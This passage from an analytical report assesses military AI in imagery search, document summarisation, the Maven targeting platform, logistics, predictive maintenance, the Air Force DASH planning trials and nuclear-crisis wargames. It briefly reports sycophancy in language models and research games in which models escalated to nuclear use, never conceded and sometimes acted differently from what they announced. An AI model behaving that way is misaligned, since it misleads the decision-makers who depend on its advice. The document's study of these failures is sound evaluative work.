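In the launcher example, an analyst has to examine 585 vehicles instead of 10,000. At one minute each, this takes just under 10 hours instead of 167. The detector misses 10 launchers, but an analyst with only a day to work without it would miss far more, because she would not have time to look at most of the pictures.

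The best argument for AI in intelligence is that there are too few analysts to review all the data. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 people. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some US drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency expects that the volume of imagery and related data could triple over the next five to ten years.

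The comparison between 60% and 84% therefore applies only to pictures that an analyst would have opened. If 100 launchers appear in pictures that no one will view, a detector that finds 60 of them has found 60 that analysts would have missed. The Maven team similarly told Manson that it thought the comparison with people was unfair, because algorithms could search vast areas and then pass what they found to a person for checking.

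People also miss things in pictures they look at. During one American raid in Maven's early days, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, according to Kraus. The anecdote doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows that people and algorithms can miss different things. When they do, using both will find more than using either alone.

The argument for using AI to search imagery is weaker once officials treat searched areas as cleared. If the detector finds nothing in a valley, the valley may be empty, or the detector may have missed something because its training data did not include similar snow cover. An analyst who knows that nobody has searched the valley will at least keep an open mind about what is there.

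### What language models get wrong in documents

Errors are harder to count in text than in image recognition, because a summary can contain nothing false and still leave out the sentence that mattered. Very little public evidence exists on how language models perform on intelligence reports. CSIS reports that an NGA official told Manson the models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from image recognition, but both figures measure speed, not accuracy. The more informative studies use civilian documents and models from 2024 and 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so the studies are a better guide to the kinds of error models make than to current error rates.

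In early 2024, Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, ran a small trial in which its own staff and Meta's Llama 2 model summarised the same public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers who had not been told that AI was involved gave the staff summaries 81% of the available marks and the model's summaries 47%. The model often missed nuance and context. Llama 2 was soon out of date, and a current model would very probably score higher, but the trial's design is worth copying because it compares a model with an agency's own staff on the agency's own task.

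AI summaries can also leave out the qualifications in their sources. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations, and instructions to avoid inaccuracy made the problem worse. This would be a serious fault in intelligence work, where "One source of uncertain reliability reports that the brigade may have left" could become "the brigade has left", and a commander who read only the summary would not know the report was in doubt.

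The usual way to reduce invented facts is retrieval, which means searching the documents for relevant passages and giving them to the model to answer from. The model can then copy a fact from the page instead of producing a likely one from its training. But the search may miss the right report, return an old one, or return a paragraph without the correction that appears two pages later. The model may also misread the passage or fill a gap from its training. If the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model uses it correctly 95% of the time when it does, about 86% of the answers will be both correct and properly supported.

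Legal research, like an analyst's work, depends on finding the right document and reading it exactly. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that retrieve cases and statutes. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. One of the tools at the lower end also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. Declining to answer is often right, but a tool can have a low hallucination rate and still not be much use.

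Citations make an AI's answers easier to check, but only if someone opens them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports journalists' assessments of more than 3,000 answers that four popular AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. News is a hard test because the facts keep changing, but that is also true of intelligence. Checking a citation can expose a bad claim, but it won't reveal a contradictory document that the search failed to return.

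Small error rates add up over a long briefing. If a briefing contains 20 factual statements and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is only 67%. The model's tone gives readers little help in finding the errors. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers have observed in experiments with leading models. An officer who asks for evidence that a site is military may get an answer that is factually correct but one-sided.

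Narrower tasks leave less room for these errors. Sorting messages into known categories is also much easier to check than summarising a war. Whitworth said an NGA system that sorts about 1,100 maritime safety messages a day had reduced data entry errors by 35% compared with earlier manual methods. This is the agency's own figure, and he did not say how many errors there had been before, but it is one of the few official claims about this kind of software that cover mistakes as well as time.

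### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?

The most widely repeated claim about Maven is that it let 20 people do the targeting work of 2,000. Probasco published the comparison in August 2024, in a study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the platform through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. She and her colleagues interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one of the exercises. She claimed that the smaller team had shown it could "match the performance" of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

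Performance here means efficiency. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, and Probasco reports no rate of wrong or missed targets for either cell. The comparison is evidence that far fewer people can process targets at a similar pace, but it does not show whether the 20 made more or fewer mistakes than the 2,000.

The settings also differed greatly. The 2003 cell was fighting an enemy, while Scarlet Dragon was a series of exercises that began with simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers in the exercises, teaching them the system and collecting complaints, so counting only the cell's staff understates the labour involved. Much of the saving in staff probably had little to do with AI. Maven gave artillery staff direct access to satellite data and replaced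 a manual chain of requests and approvals with a digital one, which would greatly reduce the number of people needed even if analysts found every target by eye.

Later versions of the claim omit some of these qualifications. Whitworth told his audience in 2025 that the corps had managed to "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell, and CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. CSIS also writes that the platform can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but neither the staffing comparison nor the number of targets in a real war can support that statement. In 2022, according to Kraus, the corps used Maven to help pass as many as 267 points of interest to Ukraine in a day, but that figure doesn't show how many the corps had identified correctly.

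Army leaders want units to work much faster, making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If all 20 members of a cell did nothing but make these decisions, each would have 72 seconds per target. That may be enough time to reject an obvious false alarm, but not to check whether a database entry is ten years old.

An exercise is a good place to measure accuracy because the organisers know where they put the practice targets. They could count how many targets the cell found, how many it missed and how many of its choices were wrong, then run the same exercise without the AI for comparison. The Maven programme hired MORSE Corporation to test the software continuously during development, so the Pentagon may already have at least some of the relevant measurements.

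## How well does AI work in logistics and maintenance?

AI forecasts are easier to check in logistics than in intelligence work. An analyst may never learn whether a vehicle in a photograph was a launcher, but a supply officer learns within days whether a battalion ran out of shells, and a mechanic often learns within weeks whether a part failed. The methods are also well established, since parcel companies and airlines use them every day. The main obstacles for the US military are poor records, along with shortages of spare parts and mechanics that a forecast can't fix.

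### Keeping the guns supplied

Maven has made Army artillery faster, so the guns will run out of shells sooner unless resupply speeds up too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a resupply system that would help forecast demand, collect stock reports, draft the order and plan the delivery. The gains they describe are estimates because the system is still a proposal.

Staff forecast demand from the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy's likely moves. Maven already stores the targets that units have planned or are still developing, and software could use those to estimate how many shells units will need. It can't predict which unplanned targets will appear tomorrow, so an officer who understands the battle would still have to decide how many shells to add for them. For example, if the planned missions need 600 shells, she might add 200.

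The system would then compare her forecast of 800 with the battalion's stock report. The Army's LOG TAK project is trying to make these reports faster and more accurate by collecting them digitally, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to feed them into Maven. If the battalion reports 900 shells, it seems to have 100 to spare. But if its staff counted before an evening mission that used 250, only 650 are left and the battalion is 150 short. Software could flag that the reported stock hadn't fallen after a recorded mission, but someone would still have to call the battalion to find out which record was wrong.

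To draft the order, the system would need data on the location and condition of ammunition stocks, trucks and supply units that is as detailed as the data Maven already has on artillery units. If two battalions are short and the depot can supply only one, the commander has to decide which matters more to the battle.

Delivery planning needs a live map that shows damage, terrain and enemy threats along each route. Army engineers are developing tools for this, because parcel companies don't deliver off-road or under fire. An algorithm could produce a delivery plan in minutes, but a person should check that the map is current and that the danger to the drivers is acceptable.

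### Scheduling a day of air strikes

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's other case study is the joint air tasking cycle, the process US staffs use to plan a day of bombing and the flights that support it. Work starts 72 hours before the flights, and some steps overlap.

| Hours before flying | What staff do | What the proposed system would do |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Set objectives | Nothing in this case study |
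| 60 to 36 | Choose and rank targets | Keep one current list in place of separate spreadsheets and slides |
| 48 to 18 | Match weapons to targets, then assign aircraft and crews | Gather information for the weapon choices and calculate the schedule |
| 18 to 12 | Write detailed orders | Draft the orders for review |

The orders cover 24 hours of flying, so three or four days can pass between a commander's guidance and the strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two authors saw its commander, General Tommy Franks, repeatedly frustrated by having to wait for targets his staff had already prepared. A few aircraft stand by for unexpected targets, but not enough to deal with dozens.

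Assigning aircraft to missions resembles parcel delivery, with weapons as the packages, bases as the warehouses, targets as the addresses and aircraft as the vans. In a simplified version where each mission needs one aircraft, let x(a,m) be 1 if aircraft a flies mission m and 0 otherwise, and let v(m) be the priority that commanders give the mission. The program searches for the assignments that maximize the sum of v(m) × x(a,m) while meeting several constraints. No aircraft can fly two missions at once, and each must be able to carry the right weapon and have a crew qualified to use it. The tankers must also have enough fuel for all the aircraft.

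Ten aircraft can be paired with ten missions in about 3.6 million ways, and a real planning cycle has hundreds of targets, plus escorts, jamming aircraft and refuelling times. Scheduling algorithms can rule out most of the combinations without examining each one. They are also useful when plans change. If a commander adds a target, planners have to take aircraft from another mission. Its tanker and escort are then no longer where or when they are needed, and moving them disrupts further missions. Software could work through these effects and show planners a few workable alternatives.

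Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI could reliably choose the weapons for a strike. The choice depends on what the commander wants to achieve, such as making a building unusable for a few days or destroying what is inside it. People also have to set the priorities. Strikes also differ from parcel deliveries because the enemy may move the target or shoot at the aircraft.

Planners need 12 to 18 hours to make the assignments, according to a 2005 Air Force dissertation. That figure may still be roughly right, since a 2024 Air Force manual keeps the 72-hour timeline. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could produce a schedule in minutes, or in a few hours with review and revision, but nobody has tested their estimate on a real cycle. The Air Force has several newer planning tools, but none appears to manage the whole process. Even with a perfect schedule, squadrons would need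 time to load weapons and brief crews.

### Missing and unreliable records

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use a hypothetical strike to explain why data are a bigger obstacle than software. The target requires four JASSM-ER cruise missiles. A squadron has two F-35s that can each carry two, and two pilots are free, so the strike looks possible. But pilots need a specific qualification to use this missile, and nobody has entered these pilots' qualifications in the system.

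The scheduling program has to treat the blank as a yes or a no. Treating it as a yes may produce a plan that the squadron can't fly, while treating it as a no may leave two usable aircraft on the ground. A better design would prompt the planner to call the squadron, but with hundreds of blanks the planner would be back to doing the work by phone.

The squadron knows which pilots are qualified, but it may keep that information in a spreadsheet that it regards as a local administrative record. Other units do the same with records of their ammunition stocks or drivers' availability. Units are often reluctant to share such files because outsiders might misread them or find mistakes. A Pentagon strategy review called for better data sharing 20 years ago, and the military has since become much better at sharing intelligence and unit locations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see relatively little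 progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, repair parts and pilots' qualifications.

Hegseth's January 2026 order should make military data easier to access, but it won make the records accurate. The Army still relies heavily on people typing in data by hand, and the U.S. Army's *Dirty Data* attributes inaccurate entries to incentives that don't reward accuracy. Busy units fill in forms to satisfy the reporting requirement, so enforcing it produces more reports without making them more accurate.

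Some errors also lean in one direction. Army officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that pilots often round up their flight hours to meet training standards. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) explains that mechanics may then service an aircraft too early because its recorded hours are too high. More data won't correct this, because the average will still be too high if most pilots round up.

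The Army has plenty of logistics data. It has combined 12 years of transactions from its main supply system to develop AI forecasts, according to the U.S. Army's *The Future of Readiness*. Collins, an Army lieutenant, wrote in 2026 that much of the service's supply and maintenance data goes unused. But developers who use old records need to find out how people produced them, and preferably check a sample against the actual stock and vehicles.

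### Predicting which parts will fail

A mechanic can replace a tyre after it bursts, at a fixed interval such as every 30,000 miles or three years, or when evidence suggests it will soon fail. The last approach is called predictive maintenance. Developers can train a model on past sensor readings and repair records to estimate each part's chance of failing in, say, the next month. Simpler versions don't need AI. For example, a railway can put a sensor beside the track and issue a warning when a passing train's wheel bearing is too hot.

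Suppose a fleet has 1,000 parts of one type and 50 of them will fail this month. Each failure costs 10 units, because it can damage other parts and strand the vehicle, while an early replacement costs 1. If mechanics wait for the failures, the total cost is 500. If they replace every part early, they prevent the failures but spend 1,000.

Now a model flags 80 parts, 40 of which would have failed. Replacing all 80 costs 80, and the 10 failures that the model missed cost another 100, for a total of 180. Half of the alarms were false, yet the model cut the cost by 64%.

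In general, replacing a part early saves money when p × F is greater than R, where p is the part's chance of failing, F is the cost of a failure and R is the cost of an early replacement. With these numbers, that means replacing any part with more than a 10% chance of failing. A model whose alarms are wrong half the time is therefore accurate enough for a mechanic, though not for an officer choosing bombing targets.

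The 10 missed failures can still do harm, despite the savings. If one of them could bring down a helicopter, F would be far higher, and mechanics should replace parts at a much lower probability of failure. They should also keep doing safety inspections even when there is no warning. Officials from the services told GAO that they had to make sure nobody set aside safety-critical scheduled work.

### What the services have achieved

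The Pentagon first told the services to pursue predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services had not fully implemented it on any of the weapon systems in its review, which excluded drones and the F-35 fighter. Some aircraft had carried suitable sensors for most of that time, but mechanics did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

The services did report savings from their limited use of the technique. The Army said it had avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years, and Air Force officials estimated savings of $5 million over two years on ten B-1 bombers. The Black Hawk savings averaged about $36 million a year, while the Defense Department was spending nearly $90 billion a year on weapon maintenance.

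These figures are the services' own estimates of what they would otherwise have spent. Army aviation officials told GAO that they were confident of the benefits but lacked the historical data to show cause and effect. After the Navy introduced a predictive tool in 2019, episodes in which jet pilots had problems such as lack of oxygen fell by about 80%, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

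Physical evidence is more convincing. On H-1 helicopters, Navy and Marine Corps mechanics found and replaced contaminated or cracked bearings before they failed. The Navy estimates that this avoided 29 emergency landings. On an Army Apache, sensors detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours.

Saving labour doesn't always make many more vehicles available. After 18 months of predictive maintenance, the Marine Corps reported 69% fewer maintenance hours and 32% less downtime for its amphibious assault vehicles, but only a 6% rise in availability. Some of the easiest savings come from finding routine work that is done too often. An Army truck unit in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours of labour in a year by adjusting tasks such as oil changes, without having to predict particular breakdowns.

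GAO also collected results from civilian transport. Industry sources credited predictive maintenance with 20% fewer roadside truck breakdowns, and railways may save 8 to 10% of their annual maintenance costs. One airline claimed that more than 95% of its maintenance prompts were valid, but that figure doesn't count failures that had no prompt. The companies have reasons to report good results, and a parcel truck with a regular route probably wears more predictably than a tank. Still, the figures suggest that ineffectiveness isn't the reason the military has been slow to adopt the method.

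GAO's follow-up on its 2022 report lists nine of the 16 recommendations as complete and seven as open. The Navy now measures results such as repair hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. As of January 2026, the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force had not shown GAO that they had specific measures or regular monitoring.

Air Force officials said in July 2026 that most of their AI maintenance work was still experimentation or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). The service uses predictive software on engines for the T-38 trainer and C-130 transport, is testing tools on the F-16, and plans to add some to the B-52 bomber within a year. Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who oversees the bomber programmes, described turning old aircraft's repair records into reliable predictions as "very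 difficult to do in practice", even though the records span decades and ought to suit these models.

### Spare parts and mechanics

The cost example assumes that 80 spare parts are available for early replacement. Waiting for failures would use 50 parts in the month, while following the model would use 90, with 80 for early replacements and 10 for missed failures. If only 30 spares were available for early replacement, and half of the parts they replaced would have failed, the total cost would be 380 instead of 180, even though the model would be just as accurate.

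The Air Force had a shortage of this kind with its KC-135 tanker aircraft. It chose components for predictive maintenance partly because it seemed to have enough spares, but after three years no replacements were available. Supply rules can add to the problem because units normally hand in a broken part before they receive a new one. The Air Force and Navy therefore had to arrange exceptions for parts that still worked but were about to fail.

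Better supply forecasts can help the Pentagon decide what to buy. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) describes Monument, an AI tool that estimates how much buying particular parts would improve the readiness of particular weapons. Patrick Kelleher, the official responsible for materiel readiness, said that the department had struggled to show "how much readiness your next marginal dollar will buy", so maintenance had lost out to other spending. A separate tool, still in development, is meant to find suppliers for the parts that Monument identifies. Kelleher gave no figures for the accuracy of Monument's estimates, but the department could check them by buying the parts and seeing whether readiness improves as predicted.

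He also said the department has too few maintenance workers for its planned work and no quick way to replace a welder who has 40 years' experience. Predictions may eventually reduce emergency repairs, but at first mechanics have to learn the new system while working through the backlog.

Crews also have to believe the predictions. During the Navy's first trial of predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew didn't act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. Their scepticism was reasonable, and it gave the developers a reason to fix the software. After the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, they acted on more of the prompts in a second trial.

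### Checking the forecasts

Suppose a model issues its list of 80 parts on the first of the month. At the end of the month, mechanics can count the failures that were not on the list to find out how many the model missed. In the intelligence example, somebody would have to search the imagery again, or find the launchers some other way, to count how many were missed.

False alarms are harder to count if mechanics follow the model's advice. Once they have replaced a part, they can't see whether it would have failed, the same difficulty as with predicted attacks. But a maintenance organisation can inspect the removed part in a workshop for cracks or wear. If a failure would be cheap and safe, it can also leave some flagged parts in place and see how many fail. Army staff can measure ammunition forecasts more directly by comparing the predicted number of shells with the number fired, if they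 also record any missions cancelled for lack of shells. Otherwise a shortage would look like low demand, and the next forecast would also be too low.

Measuring even a simple outcome, such as whether a repair finished on time, requires accurate records. Delays at the Air Force's repair depots have increased considerably since fiscal year 2019, according to GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays* reports that officials often changed an aircraft's target date after discovering unplanned work, which hid some of the delay. If an aircraft was due in June, but officials changed the date to August and delivered it then, the record could show an on-time repair. A scheduling model scored against the revised date would look better than it was. To avoid this, an agency should save each original forecast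 and block later edits.

### Supply data inside Maven

In September 2026, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that the department was extending Maven to logistics, readiness, supply chain and budget data. According to Defense One, the war with Iran had shown that planners needed a better way to match operations with a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. Combining this information with target data makes sense, because planners could then see if a plan to strike 1,000 sites would run out of missiles after 600.

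The combination also lets a clerical error quickly affect operations. Suppose Maven shows 900 missiles of one type and commanders plan to fire ten a day for 90 days. If 180 of the missiles are awaiting repair but the record lists them as ready, the usable stock will last only 72 days. Commanders may have turned down a slower plan or a different weapon because the stock looked sufficient. The error could also go unnoticed for more than two months, much longer than a missing truckload of shells would.

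Other mistakes would affect a mission the same day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give an example, based on their own experience, in which a ship reports that half of its missile launch cells have stopped working. Planners then need to know which types of Tomahawk cruise missile are in the working cells. Even an accurate total for the whole ship could lead them to assign a missile that the crew can't fire.

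## How good is AI at proposing plans and options?

AI tools can now draft whole plans, which military staffs call courses of action, in seconds. These plans are harder to check than a forecast of ammunition use, because a commander carries out at most one and never learns how the others would have gone. Most of the evidence of their quality therefore comes from exercises, where judges decide whether a plan would work, and from simulated crises.

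### How software produces a course of action

Suppose a headquarters wants an enemy radar out of action before a transport flight arrives at 18:00. The software starts with that goal and with limits such as the available aircraft, their fuel and any areas where commanders forbid strikes. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the US Air Force divides the rest of the work into three steps. The software first lists possible actions against the radar, such as bombing or jamming it. It then ranks the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action. Finally, it turns the highest-ranked pairings of action and capability into full plans by adding the support they need, such as tankers and escorts.

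A simple way to rank the plans is to score each one on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. Suppose plan A scores 0.9 for its chance of success and 0.5 for the safety of the crews, while plan B scores 0.7 and 0.9. If success carries 80% of the weight, A ranks first, with 0.82 to B's 0.74. If the two criteria count equally, B ranks first, with 0.80 to A's 0.70. Changing the weights can change the ranking even when the radar and the aircraft stay the same, so a commander needs to see the weights as well as the list.

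Optimisation software is enough when the criteria are physical quantities. It can work out whether an aircraft has the fuel to reach a radar by 18:00, and a planner can check the answer with a map and a fuel table. Other criteria require judgement, such as a commander's written guidance to avoid provoking a wider war. Someone has to decide how much each plan risks that. A language model can read the guidance and give an estimate with a persuasive explanation, but the planner has no similar way to check it.

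In its advice to commanders, CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's case studies, similarly separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. No amount of computing can determine what the enemy will do next. It therefore makes sense to use a language model to turn written guidance into a draft list of constraints, have a person correct the list, and use optimisation software to find a schedule.

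### The Air Force's planning experiments

The best public comparison of plans by AI and by military staff comes from a series of Air Force experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. They take place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, where companies write software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them tasks. The three DASH experiments in 2025 each covered one planning step. In May 2026 a larger experiment, MASH, combined all three.

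The first DASH experiment, in April 2025, focused on listing possible actions. Breaking Defense reported that, according to the Air Force, the tools made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions. Later experiments produced more detailed figures.

| Experiment | Task | Staff without AI | With AI | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Error rates similar to those of staff; about 70% valid for one company |
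| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build full plans | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for staff |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three steps | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one officer's account | No figures published |

Six company teams and one Air Force team wrote software for DASH-2. The teams watched battle managers work without AI, then had two weeks to build and test their tools. According to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools.

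The size of the speed-up depends on what is counted. The software took eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, which makes it 120 times faster. Because the software also produced more options, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that it produced 400 times as many options per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a figure of only 16-fold. None of these figures includes the time people would need to check every option fully, which would be much longer than eight seconds.

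Some of the options would have failed. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an example from Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme. The software picked an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can block its sensor. A planner could easily overlook this, because the weapon is a sensible choice on a clear day. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund said that a single correction would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. That is encouraging, because a programmer can fix a missing weather rule once for everybody, although the higher figure is an estimate.

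Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 30% of them were invalid, each problem would have about 90 bad options, and checking all 300 at a minute each would take five hours. In practice, people will look only at the top few. A tool that produces many bad options is still useful if it ranks them last, so the share of top-ranked options that work would be more informative, but the Air Force's published results don't include it.

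### Did the best tool beat the staff?

In DASH-3, American, Canadian and British personnel faced problems that included planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, judges found 48% of the human plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% of the best tool's plans. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations.

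Ohlund explained why the people did so badly, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations but not the space, naval and electronic warfare that the scenario also involved, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual data. They received about 20 pages of guidance and weapon statistics, and forgot or misremembered much of it under pressure. Software has a real advantage in recalling such material, and staff could well face the same kind of overload in a war.

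The winning company had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its tool. In a real operation, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. DASH-3 represented weather only partly, with organisers announcing events such as airfield closures by hand, so it provides little evidence about whether the tools had overcome the trouble with clouds.

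The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, and the Air Force didn't publish the scores of the others. Suppose seven tools each produce workable plans 80% of the time, and judges score 20 plans from each. The best of the seven would score about 91% on average through luck alone. Luck is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but the winner would probably score somewhat lower if the Air Force tested it again.

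The official accounts also don't define "viable and tactically valid", identify who scored the plans, or give the number of plans scored. Ohlund said the tools considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, so a workable plan presumably had to get these right. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, a partner in the experiments, collected data on operators' performance and workload in DASH-2. Nothing in the accounts suggests that outsiders scored the plans, or that the judges were unaware which ones came from software, as the reviewers were in the Australian summary trial.

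DASH-3 is good evidence that software can quickly produce workable plans for a well-described problem with carefully prepared data. It is much weaker evidence about experienced staff working on familiar problems. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

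MASH was a harder test because one company's tool passed its output to another's. An error in the first step can spoil the rest, so small error rates add up. The participants also evaluated the software, with the developers sitting behind them. This helps find faults quickly, but the scores are unlikely to be impartial. The claim of five or six tasks in the time of one comes from an Air Force captain, and the Air Force was still analysing its data when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

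In a later DASH experiment, laboratory software compared runs with and without the companies' tools in real time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the software showed operators and developers "process execution metrics" for each trial, but the article gives no times or error rates. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards problems with no perfect answer. Those will be harder to score, since two competent judges may disagree about which plan is better.

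Ranking will also matter more if the Air Force gives the computer a larger role. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that with a "human on the loop" the computer would make all the recommendations and rank them, leaving the person to "just make some final decisions". How often the software produces a bad plan does not show whether people in that role would notice one.

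### Language models in simulated crises

A plan can satisfy every fuel and weather constraint and still fail because the enemy reacts unexpectedly. Planners use wargames to explore such reactions, and the Air Force intends to use AI to develop courses of action for both sides. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis division, suggested that software "personas" of commanders might help represent the fog of war. Such a persona would be useful only if it behaved something like a real commander.

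Researchers had tested language models in simulated crises before the Air Force experiments. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues tested five models as the leaders of eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war. They tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear weapons, with no reliable pattern. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback escalated most. In that kind of training, people rate a model's answers and developers reward the preferred ones.

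Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with the scenario. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. That is a serious weakness in a tool for simulating a particular enemy.

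Payne, of King's College London, then ran more elaborate games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice in advance, and the program occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

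The models often used tactical nuclear weapons. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times the accident rule had raised a less extreme nuclear action to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing.

Results differed greatly between games with and without deadlines. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six out of eight, and its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. These are small numbers, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that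 of the scenario. A staff officer should still be wary of assuming that advice given without a deadline will stay the same once the prompt includes one.

### How the advice changes when someone asks again

A model that gives different answers to the same question is a problem even if nobody can say which answer is right. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested for this inconsistency by putting 151 scenarios to eight models from American and Chinese developers. The scenarios were varied by changing which country was making the decision and, in some versions, by adding sentences that raised the stakes. Each model received every prompt five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses.

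In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options ranged from not escalating, to threatening or using conventional force, to threatening or using nuclear weapons. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the prompts, though this varied from 25% for DeepSeek's model to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

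The answers were not random, however. Even a model that gives one answer 80% of the time and a second answer the other 20% will give the same answer on all five runs only about a third of the time (0.8^5 + 0.2^5 ≈ 0.33). On 67% of the escalation prompts, at least four of the five answers matched. But an official who asks once can't tell a firm recommendation from one that the model would reverse on the next attempt. Asking several times and showing the spread of answers would reveal the difference at little cost.

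Some of this variation arises because language models usually choose each word or part of a word partly at random. Engineers can reduce the randomness so that a model's answers vary less, but the model may then just repeat the same bad advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though only in 1.9% of its responses.

When the question also described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The country being advised had a larger effect. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias,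 because states have different nuclear doctrines and a sensible adviser might take them into account.

An earlier test of foreign-policy advice, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found a different pattern. Models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation more than the other models did. The two benchmarks used different questions and models, so a ranking of countries or models from one may not hold in the other.

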